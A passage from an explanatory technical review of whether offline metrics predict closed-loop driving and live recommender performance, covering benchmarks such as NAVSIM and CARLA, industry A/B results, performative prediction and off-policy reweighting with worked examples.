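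The negative correlation also comes largely from comparing rule-based planners with learned ones. It is much less informative about the choice developers more usually face, which is between two learned planners.

### Forecasting from the car's own motion

Dauner and colleagues also trained a version of PDM-Open that received only the car's current motion, with no information about the road or other traffic. It scored 69 offline, far above IDM's 38. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the offline score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38, as one would expect from causal confusion.

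*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found the same weakness in nuScenes, a dataset of real driving that many developers used for offline scoring. A model that received only the car's own motion could match the best published offline results. The paper attributes this partly to the dataset's imbalance. A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a clear, straight road will probably be 30 metres further on in three seconds, and a policy can predict that without a camera. The prediction fails when the car has to brake for a pedestrian, but such moments are rare.

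This shortcut works less well for longer forecasts. In nuPlan's eight-second forecasts, adding the lane's centreline raised the offline score from 69 to 85, because bends in the road can't be predicted from the car's current motion. The closed-loop score rose only from 51 to 54.

### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

Codevilla and colleagues tested only steering, on fairly simple routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) also used CARLA, but tested 82 models that controlled both steering and speed, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. It measured driving by CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations.

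The correlation with this score was 0.56 for thresholded error and 0.22 for the error based on whether the car steers left, straight or right. Both had looked promising in the earlier experiment. Aich and colleagues suggest that they worked there because the test was so simple, but the models, routes and measure of driving all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

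Their own score gives more weight to frames where the network is unsure. To measure this, they run the network on the same frame several times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and compute the variance u of its outputs. In simplified form,

uncertainty-weighted error = average of u^γ × error

where γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Suppose three runs on a straight road give steering values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, while three runs at a junction give −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The variance is 900 times as large at the junction, so with γ = 1 an error there counts 900 times as much.

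The full score adds several errors weighted in this way. Its correlation with the Driving Score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Aich and colleagues optimised the mixture of errors but do not describe testing it on models they hadn't used to optimise it, so 0.69 may be somewhat inflated. Some of the 82 models were also copies of the same network with 10% to 30% of it switched off during driving. It may be easier to identify these damaged copies with an offline score than to tell which of two sound designs is better.

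In another test, the researchers used one network's uncertainty weights to score all the others. The correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. The weights therefore seem to work mainly by marking difficult frames, and much less by capturing each model's own uncertainty. *Critical Interval MSE* uses a similar idea, but it requires someone to mark the decisive moments.

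Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison on small robot vehicles. In short tests with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with all the measures of driving. On longer outdoor routes, ordinary error in steering and speed predicted the Driving Score slightly better.

### Scoring where a plan would lead

Distance from the human's path is a poor guide to safety, because two paths can be equally far from it while only one hits a parked car. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real recordings, instead checks what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the policy does not receive any new images, so this is still offline evaluation. The composite score is

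NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying within the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, C for comfort, and EP for progress along the route. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a plan that causes a serious collision scores 0 no matter how much progress it makes.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for designs tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Across eight designs, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive's Driving Score was 0.90.

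Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between ordinary distance error and Driving Score across seven designs. The correlation calculated from their published figures is −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst Driving Score. Without TCP, which was worst on both measures, the correlation becomes +0.37, meaning that designs with larger errors tended to have higher Driving Scores.

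The NAVSIM result is much more encouraging, but it is very uncertain because it rests on eight pairs. Among the five designs with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.6. The table shows these five, with individual scores as percentages.

| Design | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
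| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |

Choosing DriveSuprim for its NAVSIM score would give a Driving Score about 6 points below the best design's. This gap is small, since the same model's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs. NAVSIM makes a larger error with SafeDrive, which ranks third of the eight designs on NAVSIM but fifth by Driving Score.

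The formula favors cautious plans. A plan that makes no progress can still score 7/12, or 58 points out of 100, if it is comfortable and stays clear of everything. SafeDrive has the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. When the formula is applied to the averages in the table, these three scores account for about four-fifths of SafeDrive's lead over VADv2. Wang and colleagues conclude that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points in CARLA for being slow or running out of time.

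Their own figures only partly support this. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two designs that overtook it in CARLA. The version of the Driving Score used here also reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Excessive caution could still lower SafeDrive's score by leaving the car stuck in traffic, but NAVSIM's fixed traffic or differences in training could also explain the drop. Under the formula, though, small gains in safety on recordings can lift a design above others that drive better.

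The progress score was the best single predictor of the Driving Score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for the collision score. All eight designs avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of the recorded scenes, so their collision scores differed little, and the low correlation does not mean that collisions are unimportant. Multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress scores gave a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full formula.

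### When the drive outlasts the plan

Wang and colleagues relied on published figures and could not rule out that some designs used different training data or components on the two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues instead ran trained policies in their own simulator and found that changed camera images explained the smaller part of the gap between offline and online performance.

The fall in correlation in longer simulations comes from a test of five policies, which were scored on four-second plans and then run for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation was still fairly high at four seconds. Five policies are too few to estimate the rate of decline, but a decline is plausible because self-induced shift has more time to build up in a longer drive, and a small delay may make the car miss a green light.

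DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher on NAVSIM than the original DiffusionDrive but drove worse in closed loop. Its developers made it by training DiffusionDrive further with reinforcement learning, using rewards computed offline. In closed loop, with traffic that reacted to the car, its driving score was 31.9 against the original's 45.3, and it completed 46% of its routes instead of 60%. Even a score that ranks existing designs well can therefore become misleading once developers train a policy to maximise it.

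Zhao and colleagues then changed how the policies chose among their candidate plans. Their method corrects the image features, scores each plan over a limited time, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. This raised the driving score of DiffusionDriveV2 to 54.0 and the original's to 62.7. The method assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other vehicles' speeds. It also scores plans with much the same formula as the final test, so some of the improvement may come from optimising for that test. But the policies were evidently already proposing better plans than those they chose.

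### More training, fewer failures

The most favourable evidence comes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of a single type, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As training compute increased, the offline loss and the distance between predicted and actual paths both fell steadily.

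For the closed-loop test, the researchers gave the models a route to follow and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others were learned models that could react. Every tenth of a second, the policy generated 128 possible paths and carried out the start of one of them. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures followed

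failures = a × C^b + K

where C is the computing power used for training, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computing power was added. Offline loss and closed-loop failures therefore improved together.

Three features of the experiment made agreement between offline scores and driving performance more likely. The models shared one design, so design differences could not affect that agreement. The researchers also adjusted the models to drive about equally assertively, so differences in assertiveness were less likely to affect the failures. Two of the three kinds of failure were departures from the human's progress, so imitating the human also improved the closed-loop results.

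Ranking the models by computing power alone would have predicted much of the improvement, just as ranking by number of demonstrations would have for Cowling's robot arms. The result is therefore weak evidence for using the loss to choose between two models trained with the same computing power.

Baniodeh and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found little transfer from offline to closed-loop performance. One of these, *Closing the Loop* (2025), examined whether more accurate predictions of other vehicles' movements lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that differences in design, size and training objective may have obscured the relationship in those studies. Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing the Waymo experiment as evidence that the relationship does not hold between designs, but the experiment did not test this.

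### Closed loop, but rarely on a road

All of these closed-loop results, except those from the small robot vehicles, come from simulators, and the scores depend on how the simulator works. On nuPlan, replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 94 when the other cars replayed their own paths, but only 80 when IDM controlled them. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 or 73.9 in CARLA, depending on how the rules treated slow driving.

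Two measures of driving from the same simulator can also be only moderately correlated. Across the networks that Codevilla and colleagues tested, the distance driven between violations had a correlation of only 0.44 with the average share of the route completed. An offline score that predicted one perfectly would therefore be a mediocre predictor of the other.

Guan and colleagues recommend testing a policy both on real recordings, using a score such as NAVSIM's, and in a simulator where traffic reacts. Neither test includes a real driver's reaction to the policy.

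## Do offline metrics predict what recommender users will do?

Driving researchers can rarely try an unproven policy on the public, but a shop or news site can show a new recommender to thousands of visitors and count their clicks. The site's logs, however, contain clicks only on what an earlier version of the system showed. Comparisons of offline scores with live results vary widely. At one extreme, the strategy that scored best offline did worst live. At the other, offline scores matched live results 97% of the time on which of two models was better.

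### Scoring a ranked list

Most recommenders output a ranked list, and developers check how high it places the items they have held out. Recall at k, written recall@k, is the share of a person's held-out items that appear in the first k places. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more credit for places nearer the top:

DCG@k = sum over places j = 1 to k of gain_j / log₂(1 + j)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

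In the simplest version, gain_j is 1 if the item in place j is held out and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone's held-out films are P and Q, and two models each rank five films.

| Model | Ranking | Recall@3 | DCG@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, P, S, Q, T | 50% | 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 | 0.65 |
| 2 | P, R, S, T, Q | 50% | 1 + 0.39 = 1.39 | 0.85 |

The best possible order starts with P and Q and has a DCG of 1.63. Both models have the same Recall@3, but the second has a higher NDCG because it puts P first. Both scores count R, S and T as mistakes, even though the person may never have seen them.

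### Good items that nobody saw

Suppose a streaming service shows films A and B to 1,000 people, but not film C. A gets 100 viewings and B gets 60. Another 10 people find C through the search box, although 200 would have watched it if the service had shown it to everyone. The log contains 170 viewings, which the developers use to compare the old recommendation list with a new one.

| List | Logged viewings it contains | Recall@2 | Viewings if shown to 1,000 people |
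|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (old) | 160 of 170 | 94% | 160 |
| A and C (new) | 110 of 170 | 65% | 300 |

The new list would nearly double the viewings but scores far worse offline. A log ten times as long would give the same result. If the developers train the next model on this log, that model will probably keep C hidden, and the next log will have the same gap, a problem called exposure bias.

Jeunen (2019) points out in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* that a missing click can mean the person disliked an item or never saw it. A log of everything the system displayed helps separate the two, because someone who has ignored a film twenty times probably doesn't want it. Jeunen also suggests measuring how far a new model's lists overlap with the lists people actually saw. The offline test is effectively a live one if the lists are identical, but heavily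 biased against the new model if they have nothing in common. Reweighting the logged clicks can correct some of this bias, but not for C, which the old system had no chance of showing.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Popular items cause the opposite error, because offline scores give a recommender credit for predicting choices people would have made without it. Suppose 300 of a news site's 1,000 readers open the top story whether or not the site recommends it. Another story attracts 20 readers without a recommendation and 80 with one. Offline, recommending the top story to everyone matches 300 clicks, and recommending the other story matches only 20. In use, recommending the top story adds no readers, and recommending the other story adds 60.

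In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst live. Recommenders that built a profile of each visitor during the visit raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35%, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

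In a follow-up paper, *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) explain that popular stories score well offline because many people read them, but recommending them has little effect on readers who have already seen them elsewhere. Their offline log came from browsing without a recommender, so an earlier recommender could not have inflated the popular stories' scores, though the site's front page could have.

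They then tested 17 offline measures as predictors of click-through rate. Accuracy was useful, but so were two others that entered their statistical model at about the same point: personalisation, which is how much the lists differ from reader to reader, and serendipity, which is higher when recommendations are both unexpected and useful. Measures of how many different stories the system ever recommended mattered less.

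### Predicting the past from the future

Many researchers create a hold-out set by hiding one randomly chosen item from each person's history. If someone has watched all three films of a trilogy and the researchers hide the second, a model that has the third in its input can easily predict the second. In real use, the system has to recommend the second film before the person has watched the third. This problem is called leakage, because the model has information during the test that it would not have in use.

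Hiding each person's most recent item keeps the model from training on that person's future choice, but it may still train on what other people did later. For example, it can use July data to predict that someone in June will choose an item nobody had heard of until July. A stricter test trains the model only on data from before a certain date and scores it on what people did afterwards. Jeunen reports that repeating such a test over successive periods changes both the scores and the ranking of algorithms.

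Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, checked whether correcting an offline metric for time and popularity helps to choose the best live model. A liquor shop, a pet shop, a fashion shop, a wholesaler and a video service each ran five versions of one recommendation method for 18 days, with users split equally between the versions. The researchers counted a recommendation as successful if the person opened one of the recommended items within ten minutes.

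Ordinary recall with random hold-outs picked the best live version 12.9% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from choosing at random. Their corrected score predicted each item only from the person's earlier choices and gave less credit for popular items. A correct recommendation counted in proportion to

p^(−β)

where p is the item's popularity. With β = 0.30, the value that worked best, a correct recommendation counts about four times as much as one for an item 100 times as popular. This score picked the best version 34.3% of the time. Increasing the penalty further did not keep improving the result.

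These percentages are 9 and 24 correct choices out of 70, from 14 list lengths at each of five businesses. The improvement is uncertain because there were only five live winners to predict, and β = 0.30 was the best of 21 values tried on the same data. Even the corrected score was wrong about two times in three.

Splitting the data by date also shows some of the error caused by changing tastes. A model trained on December's purchases and tested on January's will score lower if it recommends Christmas decorations. The test cannot measure how the new model will change people's tastes, because the people in the log never used that model.

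### Staying accurate and being best

A prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations can similarly shape what people like and buy.

Their theory treats the data as depending on the model. Let D(θ) be the data that people produce after the release of a model with settings θ. There are then two different ways for a model to be good:

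- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after release, when each candidate is scored on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a streaming service that predicts whether people will finish a crime series. Let x be 1 for fans of crime stories and −1 for everyone else. The service promotes the series more to people it expects to finish it, which makes them likelier to do so:

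predicted chance = 0.5 + θx

actual chance = 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x

The term 0.2θ is the prediction's effect on viewers. The table compares the average squared errors for three values of θ, assuming equal numbers of fans and other viewers.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance for fans | Actual chance for fans after release | Error on the stable model's log | Error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
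| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.194 | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average. The optimal model is overconfident, but it pushes fans towards finishing and others towards giving up, which makes both groups easier to predict. If the stable model is already running, an offline test on its log ranks the optimal model last of the three. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes a stable model as one whose own data cannot show that it is suboptimal.

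Regular retraining can lead to the stable model. In this example, each round changes θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a service that starts at 0.20 moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes in the model have only a limited effect on people's behaviour. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. They also proved that, under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

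"Optimal" here means only that the chosen loss is lowest. A service that minimises prediction error may do so by making its viewers more predictable, which may not be what they want.

### Eleven recommenders with simulated users

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The recommenders ranged from one that guessed at random to an "oracle" that knew everyone's true ratings. In most environments, each recommender first learned from 100,000 ratings, then recommended items to simulated users and retrained on their responses until it had 200,000 ratings.

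In all six environments, recommenders with better NDCG or lower rating error offline generally earned higher average ratings in use. But once NDCG was high, further improvements in it brought little increase in ratings.

There were also exceptions. In one environment, users grew fonder of topics that the system kept recommending, but got bored if the same topic came up too often in a short time. A recommender that gave everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same NDCG as random guessing, yet it earned much higher ratings because it changed the users' tastes. Their average preference for each topic started at about 3 on a five-point scale and rose above 4.5 for two topics. When the researchers held the users' tastes constant, the same recommender did no better than random guessing.

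Another recommender, AutoRec, began barely above random guessing but soon matched the best ones after learning from responses to its own recommendations. Rankings also depended on the amount of initial data. One method was among the best with 100,000 initial ratings but fell behind a similar method when both started with 1,000.

Two features of the experiment made a good correlation more likely. Krauth and colleagues chose the initial ratings at random from all pairs of users and items to remove exposure bias. The recommenders also differed greatly in quality, as did the prosthetic decoders that Hinson and colleagues made worse on purpose, and such differences are easier to detect than those between two good systems.

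### A travel agency with twelve live recommenders

Live comparisons are harder to find, partly because academics seldom have access to a platform to run them on, as Mancino and colleagues note. For *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018), Peska and Vojtas had access to the website of a medium-sized Czech travel agency. They scored 800 variants of three recommendation methods on 18 offline measures, then ran 12 of the variants live for a month, mainly those with the best or worst score on some measure.

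The offline measures often disagreed with each other. For 547 of the 800 variants, no other variant was at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one. A developer could therefore have justified choosing any of the 547 by deciding which measures mattered most.

Variants with better ranking scores tended to get more clicks from people who had viewed only a few tours. The relationship weakened for people who had viewed 6 to 15 tours and became negative for those who had viewed 16 or more. Peska and Vojtas suggest that experienced visitors had already seen the obvious choices, so they were more interested in something new. An average over all visitors would partly hide this reversal.

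Among people who had viewed up to five tours, the best and worst variants live had nearly identical offline ranking scores:

| Variant | NDCG@100 | Share of recommended tours that were new to the user | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best live | 0.21 | 80% | 1.12% |
| Worst live | 0.21 | 96% | 0.56% |
| Best NDCG | 0.23 | 75% | 0.82% |

The best and worst variants both recommended tours similar to those the person had viewed, and differed mainly in that the worst was set up to avoid repeating tours the person had already seen. Peska and Vojtas think it did poorly because its recommendations were too novel, since reminders can be useful when someone is still deciding on a holiday. Across all 12 variants, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.35 between NDCG and click-through rate. Choosing the variant with the highest NDCG would have meant about a quarter fewer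 clicks than the best variant received.

The whole experiment recorded 928 clicks, an average of 77 per variant, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Peska and Vojtas also trained a model to predict live results from all the offline measures together and used it to pick new variants. In a second live test, these variants had a click-through rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the previous winner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

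### Better models that brought no more bookings

Booking.com, a travel website, has tested many more models on its customers. In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) report that machine learning projects brought the company substantial business, but that improving a model's offline performance did not necessarily bring more business.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four possible reasons. The business may already have gained all it can from better predictions. The new model may produce the same list as the old one for most visitors, so few people see a change. If it changes the list for 5% of visitors and raises bookings among them by 4%, total bookings rise by only about 0.2%. Developers may also have optimised a substitute such as clicks, which need not lead to bookings. Finally, some visitors may find very accurate predictions unsettling.

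A more accurate model can also be slower. When Booking.com deliberately increased its response time by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. An offline score normally leaves out the effect of this delay because no users are waiting during the evaluation.

### Agreement in product search

The strongest agreement between offline metrics and live results comes from Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models live. They used interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and compares how well each model's products do with the same customers. This needs far fewer customers than an A/B test. They measured live performance by the number of products bought, over billions of searches.

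The researchers replayed about two million recent searches through the models offline and computed 36 scores. Most were versions of NDCG that differed in what counted as a good product.

| What counts as a good product | Agreement, all 114 pairs | Agreement, 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|
| One that the customer bought after this search | 90–94% | 94–97% |
| One with a high estimated probability of purchase | 62–75% | 66–78% |

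The best scores correctly ranked 98 of the 101 clear pairs (97%) and 107 of all 114 pairs, which means they correctly ranked 9 of the 13 close pairs (69%). Thirteen pairs are too few for a firm estimate, and the live result may itself have the wrong sign when the difference is so small. The 97% figure applies only to models whose live purchase results clearly differed.

The weaker scores are surprising because the researchers had corrected the purchase probabilities for people's tendency to buy more of whatever is at the top of the page. The correction was evidently not enough to make the probabilities a good guide to sales. These scores were also at least as precise as the others. NDCG based on purchase probability showed a statistically significant difference in more than 99% of all possible pairs of models, yet it was often higher for the model that sold less.

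### Clicks against orders

The German online shop OTTO directly tested how the choice of offline score affects live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained a single network that takes the relative weight of clicks and orders as an extra input. For two weeks in 2024, OTTO split its users into five equal groups and gave each group the same network with a different weighting, displaying about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

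The offline scores included recall@20 for clicks and order density, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. The researchers estimated how much each live measure changed when an offline score rose by 1%.

| Offline score | Live measure | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall@20 | Share of clicks that led to an order | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
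| Order density@20 | Share of clicks that led to an order | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density@20 | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

Recall therefore predicted clicks well, but higher recall went with fewer orders per click. The shop still sold more when it favoured recall, because the extra clicks outweighed the lower share that led to orders.

The experiment had millions of observations but only five versions of one network. Each successive version had higher recall and lower order density, so the results cannot separate their effects. They also don't show whether recall can be used to pick the better of two networks with different designs. The method does let a company check its offline scores against its own customers' behavior without building and running several models.

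### What separates the good predictions from the bad?

How well an offline score predicts a live test depends partly on whether both count the same behaviour. Amazon's best scores used purchases to predict purchases, and OTTO's recall used clicks to predict clicks. At swissinfo, the live test counted clicks on recommendations, but the offline score counted stories that people read without a recommender, which are a poor guide to what they will read because of a recommendation.

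Search may also be easier to score than recommendation. Someone who searches a shop for "kettle" has said what they want, and a ranking model succeeds by putting the right kettle near the top, even if the customer would have found it further down. A news recommender has to guess what someone would like to read next, and recommending a story they have already seen doesn't help. No experiment has separated this explanation from the others, since Amazon and swissinfo also differed in size, models and measures.

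Offline results for recommenders do not always reverse in live use, however. Peska and Vojtas cite a 2017 contest in which teams developed job recommenders on recorded data and then tried them on real users. Most of the teams that reached the live stage did about as well there as they had offline.

How much the competing models differ in quality also matters. Krauth and colleagues compared systems ranging from random guessing to perfect knowledge, and most of Amazon's pairs differed clearly in sales. Booking.com was improving models that already worked, so there was less to gain, and other influences such as speed could easily outweigh a small rise in accuracy. Kasalický and colleagues also compared similar models, using five settings of one method, and ordinary recall did not rank the best one first.

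## Can logged data be reweighted to estimate an untried policy?

Because of exposure bias, a new recommender model scores too low on the old model's log if it chooses differently. Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this when estimating how well a new policy would perform from data that another policy, the logging policy, produced. The simplest method gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often than the logging policy did. This can work well for single decisions, such as which picture to show with a film, if the logging policy chose partly at random. It works much less well for robots and other systems that make many decisions in a row.

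### Reweighting single decisions

Suppose a streaming service can show picture A or picture B with a film. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a | s) the probability that the new policy does. The reward is 1 if the viewer plays the film and 0 otherwise. In situation s, the new policy's average reward is

sum over actions of π(a | s) × average reward for a

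Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a | s) leaves the sum unchanged:

sum over actions of μ(a | s) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × average reward for a

We can estimate how a new policy π would do from decisions logged under another policy μ by multiplying each logged reward by the weight w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s) and averaging the results over the log. This method is called inverse propensity scoring, where "propensity" means the logging probability, μ(a | s).

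In the invented log below, the logging policy shows A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The new policy does the reverse.

| Visit | Picture | Logging probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
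| 5 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Viewers played the film in 2 of the 6 visits, or 33%. The last column adds up to 2.5, so the estimate for the new policy is 2.5 / 6, or 42%. It is higher because B led to a play in one visit out of two and A in only one out of four.

A common variant, self-normalised scoring, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. Both are 6 here. If B had come up three times by chance, the weights would have summed to 7.5, and dividing by 7.5 would have partly corrected for the extra B. The variant is slightly biased, but Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that it tends to be more accurate in practice.

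### What the log has to contain

The weights are correct only if the logging probabilities are correct. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes the safest arrangement, in which the company runs a controlled exploration policy and records the exact probability of each choice as the system makes it. Many companies lack this record and have to estimate the probabilities afterwards.

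Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested inverse propensity scoring on rules that choose which people receive an offer or a treatment under a fixed budget. The method failed in 6.3% of the test settings with exact probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, a bigger deterioration than any other problem in the benchmark caused.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If the service never showed picture C, the log has no data on C to reweight, and the formula in effect counts plays from C's viewers as zero. Checking the average weight can reveal this problem, because it should be about 1. If the new policy shows C half the time, the average will be only 0.5.

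Rare actions cause trouble too. If the old system showed C once in 1,000 visits and the new policy always shows it, each of those visits has a weight of 1,000 and a few viewers determine the result. The effective sample size measures how far the weights have reduced the useful data:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the six visits this is 36 / 9, so they are worth about as much as four visits under the new policy itself.

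Overlap depends on how often the logging policy takes the actions that the new policy prefers, so making the logging policy more random does not guarantee good overlap. As Li moved the logging policy's preferences away from the new policy's, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the log to 19%. In the least random logs, the failure rate rose from 8% to 32%. Effective sample size was useful for identifying risky logs but poor for ranking candidate policies within one log. When probabilities were badly estimated, it could be larger where the estimates were worse.

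Some systems always show the same list to the same person. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes weights based on clicks instead of whole lists, because people's clicks vary even when the lists do not. Click-based weights cannot help with an item that was on none of the lists.

When the log is suitable, the estimates can come close to live results. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), by researchers at Netflix, used self-normalised scoring to estimate how much engagement each row of titles adds to the homepage. The researchers then removed rows in 11 A/B tests and measured the loss. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the live results (R² = 0.82). The researchers tried several estimators before settling on this one and excluded rows with fewer than 100 observations, so a first attempt elsewhere may be less accurate.

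*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) still describes offline estimates as far less accurate than A/B tests, but offline estimation techniques can also improve A/B tests. If two versions of a system often make the same choice, data from users of one version can help estimate how the other performs. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses this overlap to compare the versions more precisely.

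### Why long runs defeat reweighting

In a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the weights at every step:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The environment's responses also affect how likely a run is, but their probabilities are assumed to be the same under both policies, so they cancel out.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions at 50/50 and the new policy chooses 90/10. The weight is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the favoured action and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the other. These average 1, as they should, but the average squared weight is

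0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

The effective sample is roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, which is multiplied by 1.64 at every step.

| Steps in a run | Average squared weight | Effective sample from 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 12 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 141 | 710 |
| 20 | about 20,000 | 5 |

With 20 steps, the new policy takes the favoured action every time in 12% of its runs. The logging policy does so about once in a million runs, so a log of 100,000 runs probably contains no example, and the estimate then leaves out that 12% of the new policy's behaviour. If one such run does appear, its weight is about 127,000, more than the rest of the log combined. The effective sample size computed from a real log can be larger than the table suggests, because the runs with the largest weights are usually missing.

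*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance of the reweighted estimate must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps in a run. A robot arm can take 20 steps in less than a second, so collecting more data is not a practical way to offset this growth.

One remedy is to weight situations instead of histories. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate how often each policy reaches a situation at each step and use the ratio of the two frequencies. A vehicle that has drifted left and returned to the centre is in the same situation as one that stayed there, so the method does not need to multiply weights for every step on the way. The description of the situation must include everything that affects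 the future, and the log must still contain the situations the new policy reaches.

### Predicting rewards

Another approach is to train a model that predicts the reward for each action, then average its predictions over the actions the new policy would choose. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model carries over into the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation adds a weighted correction. For single decisions, it averages

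predicted reward under π + w × (actual reward − predicted reward for the logged action)

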